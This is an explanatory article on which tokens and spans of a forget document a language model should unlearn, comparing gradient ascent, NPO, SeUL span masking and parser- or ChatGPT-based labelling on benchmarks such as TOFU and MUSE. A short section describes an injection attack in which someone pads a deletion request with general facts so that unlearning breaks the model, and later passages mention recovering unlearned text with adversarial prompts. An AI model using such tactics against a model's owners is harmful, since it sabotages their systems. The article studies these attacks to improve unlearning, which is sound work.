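# Choosing which tokens and spans of a forget document a language model should unlearn

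## How a forgetting loss acts on each token of a document

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular knowledge from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, that knowledge might be a private person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel, or advice useful to someone making a biological weapon. Some of the demand comes from laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but nobody can say which of a model's billions of parameters hold the same information. Retraining without the unwanted documents would remove the knowledge, but it is too expensive to do for every request. Most methods therefore train the finished model a little further on the documents it should forget, with the usual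 training signal reversed.

That signal acts on tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and predicts. Most tokens in an unwanted document contain nothing that anyone wants to hide, such as articles, prepositions, stock phrases and facts found in any encyclopedia. Researchers disagree about how much a method gains by leaving these tokens alone and how it could recognise them.

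### One weight for each token

A language model reads text from left to right and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. That probability is the model's *confidence* in the token, written $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. The training loss of a document is the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over its positions, so a token adds almost nothing when the model's confidence in it is close to 1 and adds more as that confidence falls.

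Because the loss is a sum over tokens, a method can treat each token differently. Each term depends on how well the model predicts a token given the true text before it. In a sentence ending in "Love Inspired", the term for "Inspired" depends on how well the model predicts that word after "Love", which may be far easier than predicting "Love".

Unlearning uses two collections of text: the *forget set*, whose knowledge the model should lose, and the *retain set*, on which it should keep its performance. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the aim as making the model behave like the *retrained model*, one that learned from the retain set only. Researchers can build that model for comparison on a small benchmark, but they can't do so for a commercial system, which is why unlearning is needed.

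Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, write the training objective in a form that covers most token-level methods. With slightly simpler symbols:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \;=\; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{retain set}} \ell_r(t) \;+\; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{forget set}} w_t \,\ell_f(t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The *retain loss* $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The *forget loss* $\ell_f$ lowers the probability of the forget set's original text. The *token weight* $w_t$ multiplies one token's forget loss. Most papers also include a constant that balances the two sums.

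Ordinary unlearning sets every $w_t$ to 1, so the word "of" gets the same weight as each token in a home address. A selective method gives high weights to *target tokens*, which carry what the model should forget, and low weights to *general tokens*, which carry ordinary language or knowledge worth keeping. If the weights can only be 0 or 1, they form a *mask*. *Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a mask to apply the forget loss only to chosen *spans*, which are unbroken runs of tokens such as a full name or an address.

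Papers also call target tokens "forget-specific", "informative", "sensitive" or "knowledge-critical", and general tokens "structural". These terms are not all defined the same way. Giving a token a weight of 0 stops the loss from acting on it directly, but its probability can still change when the loss acts on a neighbouring word, because all tokens share the same parameters.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

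The simplest forget loss is *gradient ascent*, which flips the sign of the training loss: $\ell_f(t) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Minimizing it drives the probability the model assigns to the original token towards zero.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. To their knowledge, nobody had tried to unlearn specific token sequences before. They used GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 200-token passages that an attacker could extract from them. They ran gradient ascent on every token of 32 passages at once, with no retain loss, and stopped when the model did no better on those passages than on text outside its training data, by two measures. *Memorization accuracy* is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the true next token. *Extraction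 likelihood* is measured by prompting the model with increasingly long openings of a passage and counting the ten-token runs in its continuation that also occur in the true remainder.

For the largest model, extraction likelihood fell from 70.4% to 1.6%, while average accuracy on nine standard language tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model was damaged more, with its average score on four dialogue tasks falling from 9.4 to 2.6. Unlearning 128 passages at once did substantial damage at every model size, but most of that damage disappeared when Jang and colleagues unlearned the same passages in four successive batches. The damage also depended on the kind of text. After ten rounds of unlearning on eight passages, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost an average of 0.4 points of accuracy when the passages were emails from the energy company Enron, and 4.5 points when they came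 from the background sections of US patents.

Gradient ascent lowers $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the true token. The model computes a raw score for each candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the true token's score is $1-p$. A token with probability 0.99 therefore gets a push of 0.01 on its score, while a token already down to 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Even when all tokens have equal weight, gradient ascent pushes hardest on those the model has already forgotten. $\log p$ also has no lower bound, so gradient ascent can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their runs on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, gradient ascent on its own briefly improved forgetting, but then the model's general performance dropped to zero and it produced gibberish.

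Their remedy is *negative preference optimization*, or NPO. It comes from a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected; NPO drops the preferred answer and treats the forget text as the rejected one. For a question $x$ and answer $y$ the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

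where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive setting. Differentiate this and the gradient of gradient ascent comes back, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier. As the answer becomes less likely, the multiplier shrinks towards 0 and the pushing stops. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer of 20 tokens, each now ten times less likely than before: $r$ is $10^{-20}$, $r^{\beta}$ is 0.01, and the multiplier has dropped to about 0.02. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

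Zhang and colleagues report that NPO, combined with a retain loss, gave the first reasonable results on forgetting half of TOFU, when earlier methods already struggled to forget a tenth. But *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which compares the gradients of NPO and gradient ascent, finds that gradient ascent is stronger at removing the targeted data.

For token selection, the important detail is that $r$ belongs to the whole answer. Every token in the answer gets the same multiplier, so NPO decides when to stop pushing on a sentence and leaves open which of its words to push. (Later methods put a similar brake on each token separately, shrinking its forget loss as its confidence falls, which is known as *saturation weighting*.)

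### Four running examples

It helps to have definite text in view, because a definition that looks obvious on one document can fail on the next.

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a TOFU question about which genre an author mostly wrote in. The answer is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". Only the last two of its twelve words give the genre. The other ten repeat the question or are there for grammar, but uniform weights penalise all twelve equally. This is about as easy a case as selection will get, yet someone could still object that if the aim is to erase every trace of the author, her name is a target too, which makes four words instead of two.

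Another TOFU answer, also from Koh and colleagues, says of the parents of an invented writer, Carmen Montenegro, that "her mother worked as a Waiter/Waitress, while her father was an Optometrist". "Waiter" is a common word that the model needs for conversations about restaurants. The model should unlearn the link between this woman and this job, and only the word's position in the sentence carries that link, so a list of rare or sensitive words would miss it. The word is also split into tokens, and after the first token, "Wait", the model can more or less predict the rest.

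Wang and colleagues show a document from their forget set in which an email address (masked in print) appears at the top of a standard software licence: "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy". The address is private, but the licence, which fills nearly the whole document, is boilerplate that a programmer might reasonably ask a model to reproduce. Extraction likelihood counts every ten-token run equally, so a model that had forgotten the address but kept the licence would score as if it had forgotten almost nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore add versions of both of Jang's measures that count only the sensitive spans.

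**The novel passage.** The last text is invented and stands for a page of a novel under copyright: "The rain had stopped by the time she found the key, and nobody was left in the house to ask what it opened." It contains no name, number or date. Its individual words are harmless, and so are most pairs of them, but the sequence is protected. Selecting all 23 words as targets is the same as weighting them uniformly. Selecting only a few words, to interrupt the recitation at those points, works only if the model doesn't resume the passage a word later. Definitions built on "the words that answer the question" don't apply, because there is no question.

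### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned these facts anywhere else, so retraining a model without them takes little compute. Inventing the authors also produced short, tidy answers, most of them closer to the genre sentence than to the novel passage.

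*MUSE* (2024) tests unlearning on longer text, either news articles or the Harry Potter books. It scores the model on six properties, including verbatim recall, privacy leakage and usefulness. For the news articles, *MUSE* instructs GPT-4 to write questions that can be answered only from the given excerpt, and to copy the shortest sufficient phrase from the excerpt as the answer.

RWKU, which Jin and colleagues released in 2024, covers 200 real, famous people whom a model knows from its original training. It tests this knowledge with fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and adversarial rewordings, and also checks whether the model still knows neighbouring facts that it should keep. Yüce and colleagues unlearn ten of the people together and, because RWKU has no retain set, use ten others as one.

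WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy of Li and colleagues (2024), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A successful unlearning method lowers accuracy on these questions towards chance while preserving accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Multiple choice is poorly suited to studying token selection because, as Koh and colleagues note, it does not test forgetting at a fine grain.

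### The measures, and two meanings of "forget quality"

Some quantities describe a single token and serve to choose targets. Confidence is one. Another is *entropy*, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The two can come apart. Suppose the model gives the true token a probability of one half. If a single rival holds the other half, entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the other half is spread evenly over 128,000 rivals, entropy is about 6.6, at exactly the same confidence.

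To check whether a score picks the right tokens, researchers need *oracle labels*, which mark the target tokens. People or a strong language model make these labels, and researchers treat them as correct for the experiment. They usually summarize the result with the *AUROC*, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen target token above a randomly chosen general token. Guessing gives 50%. The genre sentence, counting words as tokens, has 2 target tokens and 10 general tokens, which make 20 pairs. If a score ranks the target higher in 15 of those pairs, its AUROC is 75%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so two methods with the same AUROC can assign very different weights. Yüce and colleagues and Koh and colleagues both report AUROCs on TOFU, but their oracle labels come from different sources, so their figures aren't exactly comparable.

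Other measures apply to the model after unlearning. TOFU's *model utility* combines several scores on material that unlearning should preserve: the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. TOFU bases its measure of forgetting on the *truth ratio*. For each question, this ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, after adjusting for length. If the model has retained the fact, it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so the ratio is low.

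*TOFU forget quality* compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget questions with the retrained model's. The score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Higher is better, and a score above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference between the two models. Koh and colleagues report the negative logarithm of the p-value, so in their results lower is better and the threshold is 1.3.

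Forget quality is a p-value, and it depends heavily on the amount of data as well as on the size of the difference. Koh and colleagues report it for a 3-billion-parameter model that has not unlearned anything. The model scores around $10^{-27}$ on the 10% split, which has 400 forget questions, but about 0.014 on the 1% split, which has 40. The second score is not far below the passing threshold, so passing on the small split is weak evidence that a method works.

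Yüce and colleagues define "forget quality" differently. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, grades the unlearned model's answers to several paraphrases of each forget question, with and without related examples in the prompt, and only the worst case counts. Forget quality is the relative fall in this score from the original model, and retain degradation is the relative fall in the average score on retain questions. *Judge-based unlearning quality* is forget quality minus retain degradation, with a floor at zero. It doesn't use the retrained model as a reference, so a method can score 100 by removing answers that a retrained model would have guessed correctly. On 440 answers, the judge agreed with human graders about 96% of the time.

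The two scales give very different results for NPO on the 10% split. Both teams ran it on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, each with its own settings. In the judge-based results, the forget score falls from 93.1 to 41.0, so a little under half of the original score remains. The retain score falls from 43.0 to 42.4. These scores give a forget quality of 56.0, a retain degradation of 1.4 and an unlearning quality of 54.6. Koh and colleagues report a negative logarithm of 1.029, which is a p-value of roughly 0.09, so by TOFU's test their model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the data.

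## The case for sparing most of the text

The case for penalising tokens like "Inspired" and sparing tokens like "of" has three premises. First, only a few tokens in a forget document carry the information to be unlearned. Second, penalising the other tokens changes behaviour that the model needs elsewhere. Third, penalising only the few target tokens is still enough to make the model forget the information. If all three are true, penalising every token equally harms the model without helping it forget. But any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

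### How few tokens carry the target

Wang and colleagues measured the share of private data directly by asking two annotators to mark the sensitive parts of 50 documents from their forget set. The annotators marked an average of 1.8 spans per document, or 3.1% of the text, which is about six tokens in a 200-token passage. The documents were a mixed sample from a large training corpus, so the share would presumably be higher in medical records, for example.

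In the TOFU genre sentence, two of the twelve words are the target for unlearning. In the novel passage, the whole sequence is the target, so the case for sparing most of the text does not apply.

In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) ranked the tokens of each TOFU answer by an importance score and varied the fraction they penalised from 10% to 60%. Penalising the top 20% worked best, both for removing the forget answers and for keeping the others. At 10% the model retained more of the target, and at 60% the results were close to those of penalising everything. A fifth of an answer is a few words, which fits the genre sentence. But the best fraction also depends on the ranking, because with a poor score more tokens must be penalised to include the same words.

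### SeUL against full gradient ascent

The first direct test of sparing the rest came from Wang and colleagues, who released the span-masking method SeUL in 2024 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2025. They compared SeUL, which applies gradient ascent only to chosen spans, with gradient ascent on the full text, as Jang and colleagues ran it. Both methods unlearned the same 32 passages on five models without a retain loss, and each result is an average over five runs. SeUL chose its spans by a rule based on the original model's confidence. In the 50-document sample, this rule selected 13.7% of the text, more than four times what the annotators had marked.

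Wang and colleagues checked whether the sensitive parts had gone with their sensitive-span versions of Jang's two measures. *Sensitive memorization accuracy*, or S-MA, is the share of sensitive tokens that the model still predicts correctly:

$$\text{S-MA}(x) = \frac{\text{number of sensitive tokens that are the model's top prediction}}{\text{number of sensitive tokens}}$$

For example, a 200-token software licence might have a six-token email address at the top. If the model predicts three of the address tokens and all of the remaining text, its ordinary memorization accuracy is 98.5% and its S-MA is 50%.

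*Sensitive extraction likelihood*, or S-EL, applies the same restriction to generated text:

$$\text{S-EL}_{10}(x) = \frac{1}{T-10}\sum_{t=1}^{T-10} \text{S-OVL}_{10}\big(f(x_{<t}),\, x_{\geq t}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the document and $f(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation of the document's opening. S-OVL is calculated from the ten-token runs in the continuation that contain part of a sensitive span. It is the share of those runs whose sensitive part also occurs in the true remainder. The printed formula for S-OVL has the same runs in the numerator and denominator, so it equals 1 whenever it is defined. Wang and colleagues' explanation in words is the better guide to what they meant. ChatGPT, not the annotators, marked the sensitive spans for both measures.

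SeUL removed the sensitive text at least as well as full ascent. Its S-MA was lower on all five models (12.3% against 22.3% on Llama 2, for example), and its S-EL was lower on four. The harm from unlearning appears in four dialogue tasks. F1 measures the overlap between the model's reply and a reference reply, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference text, so lower is better.

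| Model | F1 before | F1, full ascent | F1, SeUL | Perplexity before | Perplexity, full ascent | Perplexity, SeUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 7.4 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 43.6 | 539.1 | 179.8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 12.3 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 26.0 | 32.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 12.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 23.3 | 30.1 | 26.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 17.0 |

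SeUL's F1 advantage over full ascent is largest on the smallest model, where full ascent cut F1 from 7.4 to 1.1 and SeUL left it at 7.8. SeUL still damaged that model, quadrupling its perplexity from 43.6 to 179.8, though full ascent raised it to 539.1. On the larger models, the F1 advantage shrinks to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 points, and on Mistral full ascent has the better F1. SeUL has lower perplexity than full ascent on every model.

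Results on eight classification tests are similar. On the three GPT-Neo models, full ascent and SeUL are within 0.3 points of each other. On Mistral, average accuracy fell from 62.5% to 53.3% under full ascent and to 55.7% under SeUL, so sparing more than four-fifths of the text avoided about a quarter of the loss. If penalising general tokens were the main cause of the damage, one would expect sparing them to avoid much more of it.

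The stopping rule may be part of the explanation. Both methods trained the model until extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy over *all* tokens fell below Jang's thresholds, so SeUL had to continue until the model failed on the licence as well as the address. On the 125-million-parameter model, overall memorization accuracy ended at 29.5%. Even if the model got every penalised token wrong, it must also have got about two-thirds of the spared ones wrong. In a further run on this model, Wang and colleagues used spans that ChatGPT had marked and stopped once S-EL and S-MA were as low as SeUL's, and perplexity ended at 102.4. But that run changed both the spans and the stopping rule, so it's hard to know which helped.

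### The injection test

Someone could try to sabotage a model by pasting general knowledge into their own data and then demanding that the company delete it. Full ascent would unlearn the general knowledge along with the data. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Trump is the 45th president of the United States" to every forget document, ran full ascent and SeUL on GPT-Neo 1.3B, and prompted the resulting models with "Trump is the 45th". The SeUL model continued with "president of the United States", as the original model had. The full ascent model produced a fragment of a headline about Election Day.

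Wang and colleagues show only that one completion and give no success rate over many injected facts or differently worded prompts. The example also suits SeUL's selection rule, which picks tokens that the original model predicts poorly. The model already completed this sentence easily, so the rule would tend to skip it. If an attacker chose a true but less familiar fact, SeUL might penalise it too. Still, the completion clearly illustrates the second premise, because full ascent broke a sentence unrelated to anyone's private data.

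### What a retain loss already repairs

Neither method in the SeUL comparison used a retain loss, which later work usually adds. A retain set is full of ordinary words, so if the forget loss lowers the probability of "of", the retain loss may raise it again. The damage may then never appear, and there would be less reason to choose tokens carefully.

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that SeUL lacks. It tests uniform ascent alone, uniform ascent with training on the retain set, and ascent on selected tokens with the same retain training. It uses two versions of its selector, which both pick tokens by comparing the predictions of two helper models.

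| Score on retained material (higher is better) | Before | Uniform ascent | Uniform ascent + retain training | Selected tokens + retain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, knowledge | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.19–0.20 |
| TOFU, truth-ratio score | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.44–0.48 |

Retain training restores most of the lost performance on both benchmarks. On the news articles, selection adds 0.02 or 0.03, and the model still scores far below its original level. On TOFU, selection recovers most or all of the remaining loss, but uniform NPO with the same retain training also reaches 0.48.

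Yüce and colleagues used a retain loss throughout, and their results suggest that the remaining damage falls on the material most like the forget set, not on general knowledge. After uniform ascent on a tenth of TOFU, their one-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 45.1% before, but its answers about the retained authors got 13.0% worse. Restricting ascent to the oracle labels cut this degradation to 7.9%, and uniform NPO cut it to 1.4% without any labels. These are single runs, but the difference between 7.9% and 1.4% is large.

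Koh and colleagues found an even smaller benefit to model utility on the same split and model size. Uniform ascent with a retain loss reduced utility by 4.3%, and weighting tokens by entropy reduced it by 3.5%. The retrained model scores 1.1% below the original. Forgetting changed more noticeably, with the negative logarithm of TOFU forget quality improving from 2.64, a fail, to 0.49, a pass. Forgetting also improved in the experiment with oracle labels, from 37.8 to 47.4 on the judge's scale. This makes sense if a method that does less collateral damage can be applied more aggressively. With a retain loss, selection may mainly improve forgetting.

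Wu and Zhou report a larger benefit from selection. They measured *extraction strength*, roughly the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the rest. On the retained authors, Llama 2 7B started at 0.84 and fell to 0.42 under uniform ascent, but to 0.63 when they penalised only the top fifth of tokens. Selection also removed more of the forget answers, leaving an extraction strength of 0.07 instead of 0.16. Wu and Zhou fixed the weight of their retain loss at 0.1, whereas Yüce and colleagues tuned theirs for each method. A weak retain loss leaves more damage for selection to prevent, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

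A possible counterexample comes from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), which uses a forget loss that trains the model towards maximum entropy. Most methods apply the forget loss only to the answer, but with this loss on TOFU, leaving out the question made performance on the retain set less stable. Questions are a special case because they name the author whom the model should forget, but the result still shows that penalising fewer tokens doesn't automatically protect a model.

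### Whether the target still goes

The third premise has reasonable support on short answers. Koh and colleagues measured the average probability that a model assigns to the words carrying the answer. It was 0.957 before unlearning and 0.415 in the retrained model, where it stayed above zero because some answers can be partly guessed from context. On the 10% split, uniform ascent reduced it to 0.578, while entropy weighting reduced it to 0.415, matching the retrained value to three decimal places. On the 5% split, the retrained value was 0.384. Uniform ascent overshot it, reaching 0.309, and entropy weighting reached 0.365.

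The loss can therefore be concentrated on a few words without leaving more of the target behind, as long as they are the right words. A mask that covered only named entities did leave more behind, with the probability still at 0.647 on the 10% split, because a parser that extracts names misses words like "Waiter".

These probabilities assume the true preceding text, but a user's prompt may lead the model to different text. Koh and colleagues point out that a small change in an early token can alter everything the model writes afterwards. Wu and Zhou worry that unlearning a sparse set of tokens may leave traces that someone could recover with adversarial prompts or a little retraining. They did not test for this, but it is the obvious danger for the novel passage.

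### A signal-to-noise theorem

Wu and Zhou also give a mathematical argument for selection. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the forget loss on token $t$, which is the direction in parameter space that this one token contributes to an update. The whole update is $\hat g = \sum_t w_t\, g_t$. They suppose that there is a set of directions $\mathcal{U}$ along which movement removes the target, and that movement perpendicular to $\mathcal{U}$ mostly interferes with what the model should keep. Writing $P_{\mathcal{U}}$ and $P_{\perp}$ for the parts of a vector along $\mathcal{U}$ and perpendicular to it, they define

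$$\text{SNR}(\hat g) = \frac{\lVert P_{\mathcal{U}}\,\hat g\rVert^2}{\lVert P_{\perp}\,\hat g\rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the signal and the denominator is the noise. Of the document's $T$ tokens, $K$ are critical, meaning their expected gradients lie in $\mathcal{U}$. Wu and Zhou assume that the expected gradient of every other token is perpendicular to $\mathcal{U}$.

Squaring the sum in $\hat g$ produces one noise term for each token and a cross term for each pair. If the correlation between the noise of any two tokens is at most $\rho$, the cross terms are limited too, and

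$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_{\perp}\,\hat g\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \big(1+\rho(T-1)\big)\sum_{t} w_t^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_{\perp}\, g_t\rVert^2$$

Suppose every token has the same expected noise, $\nu^2$. The sum on the right is then $T\nu^2$ with uniform weights and $K\nu^2$ with a mask that keeps only the critical tokens. The factor in front is the same in both cases, and so is the expected signal, because the critical tokens have a weight of 1 either way. Wu and Zhou conclude that selection improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of order $T/K$, which is about 6.7 for an answer of 20 tokens with 3 critical ones. A real selector is less exact, and if it has to mark six tokens to be sure of including the three, the factor drops to 3.3.

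The bound on the noise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the factor $T/K$ comes from dividing one upper limit by another. If one person has at most £20 and another has at most £3, the first is not necessarily richer. The noise from general tokens could partly cancel, which would make a uniform update much less noisy than its upper limit. Proving a gain would require a *lower* limit on the uniform update's noise, and that needs a further assumption about how the tokens' gradients combine.

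The assumption about general tokens is a more serious problem because it is close to what the theorem is supposed to show. If general tokens contribute nothing to forgetting on average and only interfere with the rest, leaving them out helps almost by definition. SeUL's results suggest that real gradients don't behave this way. For a small step, penalising one token changes another's log-probability in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, so if the gradients were perpendicular, the second token's log-probability would barely change. Yet when SeUL penalised a small part of each document on Llama 2, memorization accuracy over all tokens fell from 73.2% to 13.9%. Those runs took about seven passes through the data, so an argument about small steps is only a rough guide, but the drop is very large for gradients that are assumed to be separate.

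### Masks chosen at random

Some of the gains may come from weaker unlearning overall rather than from the choice of tokens. A mask that spares 80% of the tokens also removes much of the total gradient, and weaker updates do less damage whichever tokens are spared. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that their mask changes the size of the gradient. Koh and colleagues avoid part of the problem by scaling their weights to add up to the length of the answer.

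The natural control is to penalise the same number of randomly chosen tokens, with the same loss and retain loss, and compare the models at equal forgetting. If random tokens worked as well, there would be no point in finding the right words. Neither the SeUL comparison nor Wu and Zhou's experiments include this control.

How such a control draws its random words would matter. Two words drawn from the twelve in the genre sentence include at least one target word about a third of the time. If the draw is fixed for the whole run, the control never penalises a target word in most sentences of this kind. With a new draw on each of ten passes, it penalises every word between one and two times on average, and becomes a weak version of uniform ascent.

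Some existing runs come close to testing whether the benefit comes from penalising the right words or from a smaller total penalty. Yüce and colleagues train a small scorer to assign the token weights from the model's internal states. When they trained the scorer on the original model only, where it fails to locate the target words, and then froze it for unlearning, forget quality was 35.0 and retain degradation 9.0. A scorer taken from a completed unlearning run and frozen in the same way gave 73.7 and 2.1. The forget loss was the same, so the placement of the weights seems to matter a good deal. The entity mask that Koh and colleagues tried reduced utility nearly as much as uniform ascent, 3.9% against 4.3%, and produced much less forgetting. Wu and Zhou's result at 10% also counts against the smaller penalty as the explanation, because penalising fewer tokens than the best setting preserved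 the retained answers slightly worse. But none of these comparisons holds the total penalty fixed while moving it from the right words to random ones, so how much each factor contributes remains unclear.

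## Targets marked by human labels, parsers and language models

The plainest definition of a target token is based on meaning. A token is a target if a reader would say that it states the unwanted fact. This definition doesn't depend on the model, so someone can label a forget document before unlearning starts, and anyone who disagrees can point to specific words. But "the unwanted fact" could mean whatever is sensitive, whatever answers the question that comes with the document, or whatever names the subject, and these readings pick out different words in the running examples.

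| Text | Sensitive | Answers the question | Names the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre sentence | nothing, probably | "Love Inspired" | "Aysha Al-Hashim" |
| Parents' jobs | both jobs, perhaps | "Waiter/Waitress", "Optometrist" | "Carmen Montenegro" |
| Software licence | the email address | there is no question | the address, if it contains a name |
| Novel passage | nothing | there is no question | nothing |

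Copyright protects the whole sentence in the novel passage, but none of its words count as targets under any reading of the definition. Defining targets by meaning is therefore of little use for copyrighted prose.

The choice of reading changes the labels a lot, even on one benchmark. The oracle labels that Koh and colleagues use for TOFU cover only the core answer, and names repeated from the question count as general tokens. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) targets more broadly, marking every sensitive attribute that an answer adds to its question. It reports 1,739 such spans in 400 TOFU answers, more than four per answer, with an average length of 27.1. If that length is in characters, as seems likely, the marked text averages about 118 characters per answer, while the entire genre sentence has only 81. Selective unlearning of TOFU could therefore mean penalising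 a couple of words in each answer or a large part of it.

### How well software matched two human readers

Wang and colleagues ran three automatic labellers on the 50 documents in which their two annotators had marked sensitive text, and counted how many of the human-marked spans each labeller found.

| Labeller | Spans per document | Share of text marked | Human spans found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.8 | 3.1% | – |
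| Named-entity recognition | 19.2 | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Low-probability rule | 8.6 | 13.7% | 72.0% |
| ChatGPT in two stages | 4.5 | 9.5% | 75.1% |

Named-entity recognition software finds the names of people, places, organisations and similar entities. It marked almost three times as much text as the annotators did but found only about one in twenty of their spans. Most names in a short piece of web text are public, and a private detail may not be a name.

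The low-probability rule, which SeUL uses to choose its spans, found 72.0% of the human-marked spans, and ChatGPT found 75.1%. Fifty documents with 1.8 spans each contain about 90 spans, so the difference is roughly three spans. ChatGPT's clearer advantage is that it marked less text.

The last column shows how much of the human-marked text each method found, with no penalty for false positives, which were common. The annotators marked 3.1% of the text and ChatGPT marked 9.5%, so at least two-thirds of what ChatGPT marked was text the annotators had not marked. For the low-probability rule, the share was at least three-quarters.

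Wang and colleagues use ChatGPT to label sensitive spans in two stages. First, they show it a few worked examples and ask it to list the sensitive spans in a document. They use a string match to discard any span that doesn't occur word for word in the text. In the second stage, they give ChatGPT the remaining spans without the document, ask it to score each one 0, 1 or 2 for sensitivity, and drop those that score 0. The idea is that scoring the spans afresh catches more mistakes than asking a model whether its earlier answer was right.

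Hiding the document works well for an email address, which looks private in any context, but much less well for the Montenegro answer, because "Waiter" on its own would presumably score 0. The second stage therefore favours targets that are sensitive in isolation and can miss associations between ordinary words.

The run on GPT-Neo 125M that used ChatGPT's spans ended at a perplexity of 102.4 instead of 179.8, and took an average of 13.0 passes through the data instead of 16.2. Average accuracy on the classification tasks rose only from 41.0% to 41.5%, and the dialogue F1 score stayed at 7.8. The stopping rule also changed, and the comparison is somewhat circular because ChatGPT's spans define the sensitive-text measures used to decide when the run could stop.

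### Nouns and names

Labelling words with a parser is cheaper than paying people to do it. The parser assigns each word a grammatical category, and a mask can then keep only the categories that tend to carry facts. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose this in *UNDIAL* as a variant of their unlearning method. The basic method takes the original model's raw scores at each position, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of the true token, and trains the model to reproduce the resulting probabilities. Training therefore has a fixed target, unlike in gradient ascent. For example, if the original model gave the true token a probability of 0.9, its odds were 9 to 1. With $\gamma = 3$, the odds fall by a factor of about 20 and the new probability is 0.31.

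The variant, FUNDIAL, applies this loss only to nouns and named entities, which Dong and colleagues extract with the open-source parser spaCy. They concede that deciding which tokens are sensitive "can be subjective and challenging" and offer this selection as a simple approximation. They also report that restricting the loss to these words can work better than applying it to every token.

The mask has a weakness on question-and-answer text, because spaCy classifies words by kind without using the question. In the genre sentence, "author" is a noun and "Aysha Al-Hashim" is a name, so both are candidates for the mask, although the question already contains them. Koh and colleagues often found such redundant marking. A user who asks about Aysha Al-Hashim learns nothing from seeing her name again, and penalising the name may make it harder for the model to write any sentence about her. Marking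 the name is right only if the requester wants every trace of the author removed.

Koh and colleagues tested both masks on TOFU, using gradient ascent with a retain loss. The scores below are negative logarithms of forget quality, so lower is better and a score under 1.3 passes.

| Model and split | All tokens | Entities only | Nouns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 10% | 2.64 | 7.97 | 2.75 |
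| Llama 3.2 1B, 5% | 3.37 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 10% | 4.74 | 7.22 | 7.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 5% | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Llama 2 7B, 10% | 6.17 | 5.67 | 8.36 |
| Llama 2 7B, 5% | 1.17 | 12.88 | 2.68 |

The entity mask produced better forgetting than uniform ascent in two of the six cases, and the noun mask did in one. On Llama 2 with the 5% split, the entity mask left the model with exactly the score it had before unlearning. The results vary too much for any single row to mean much, but together they give little reason to prefer either mask to uniform ascent.

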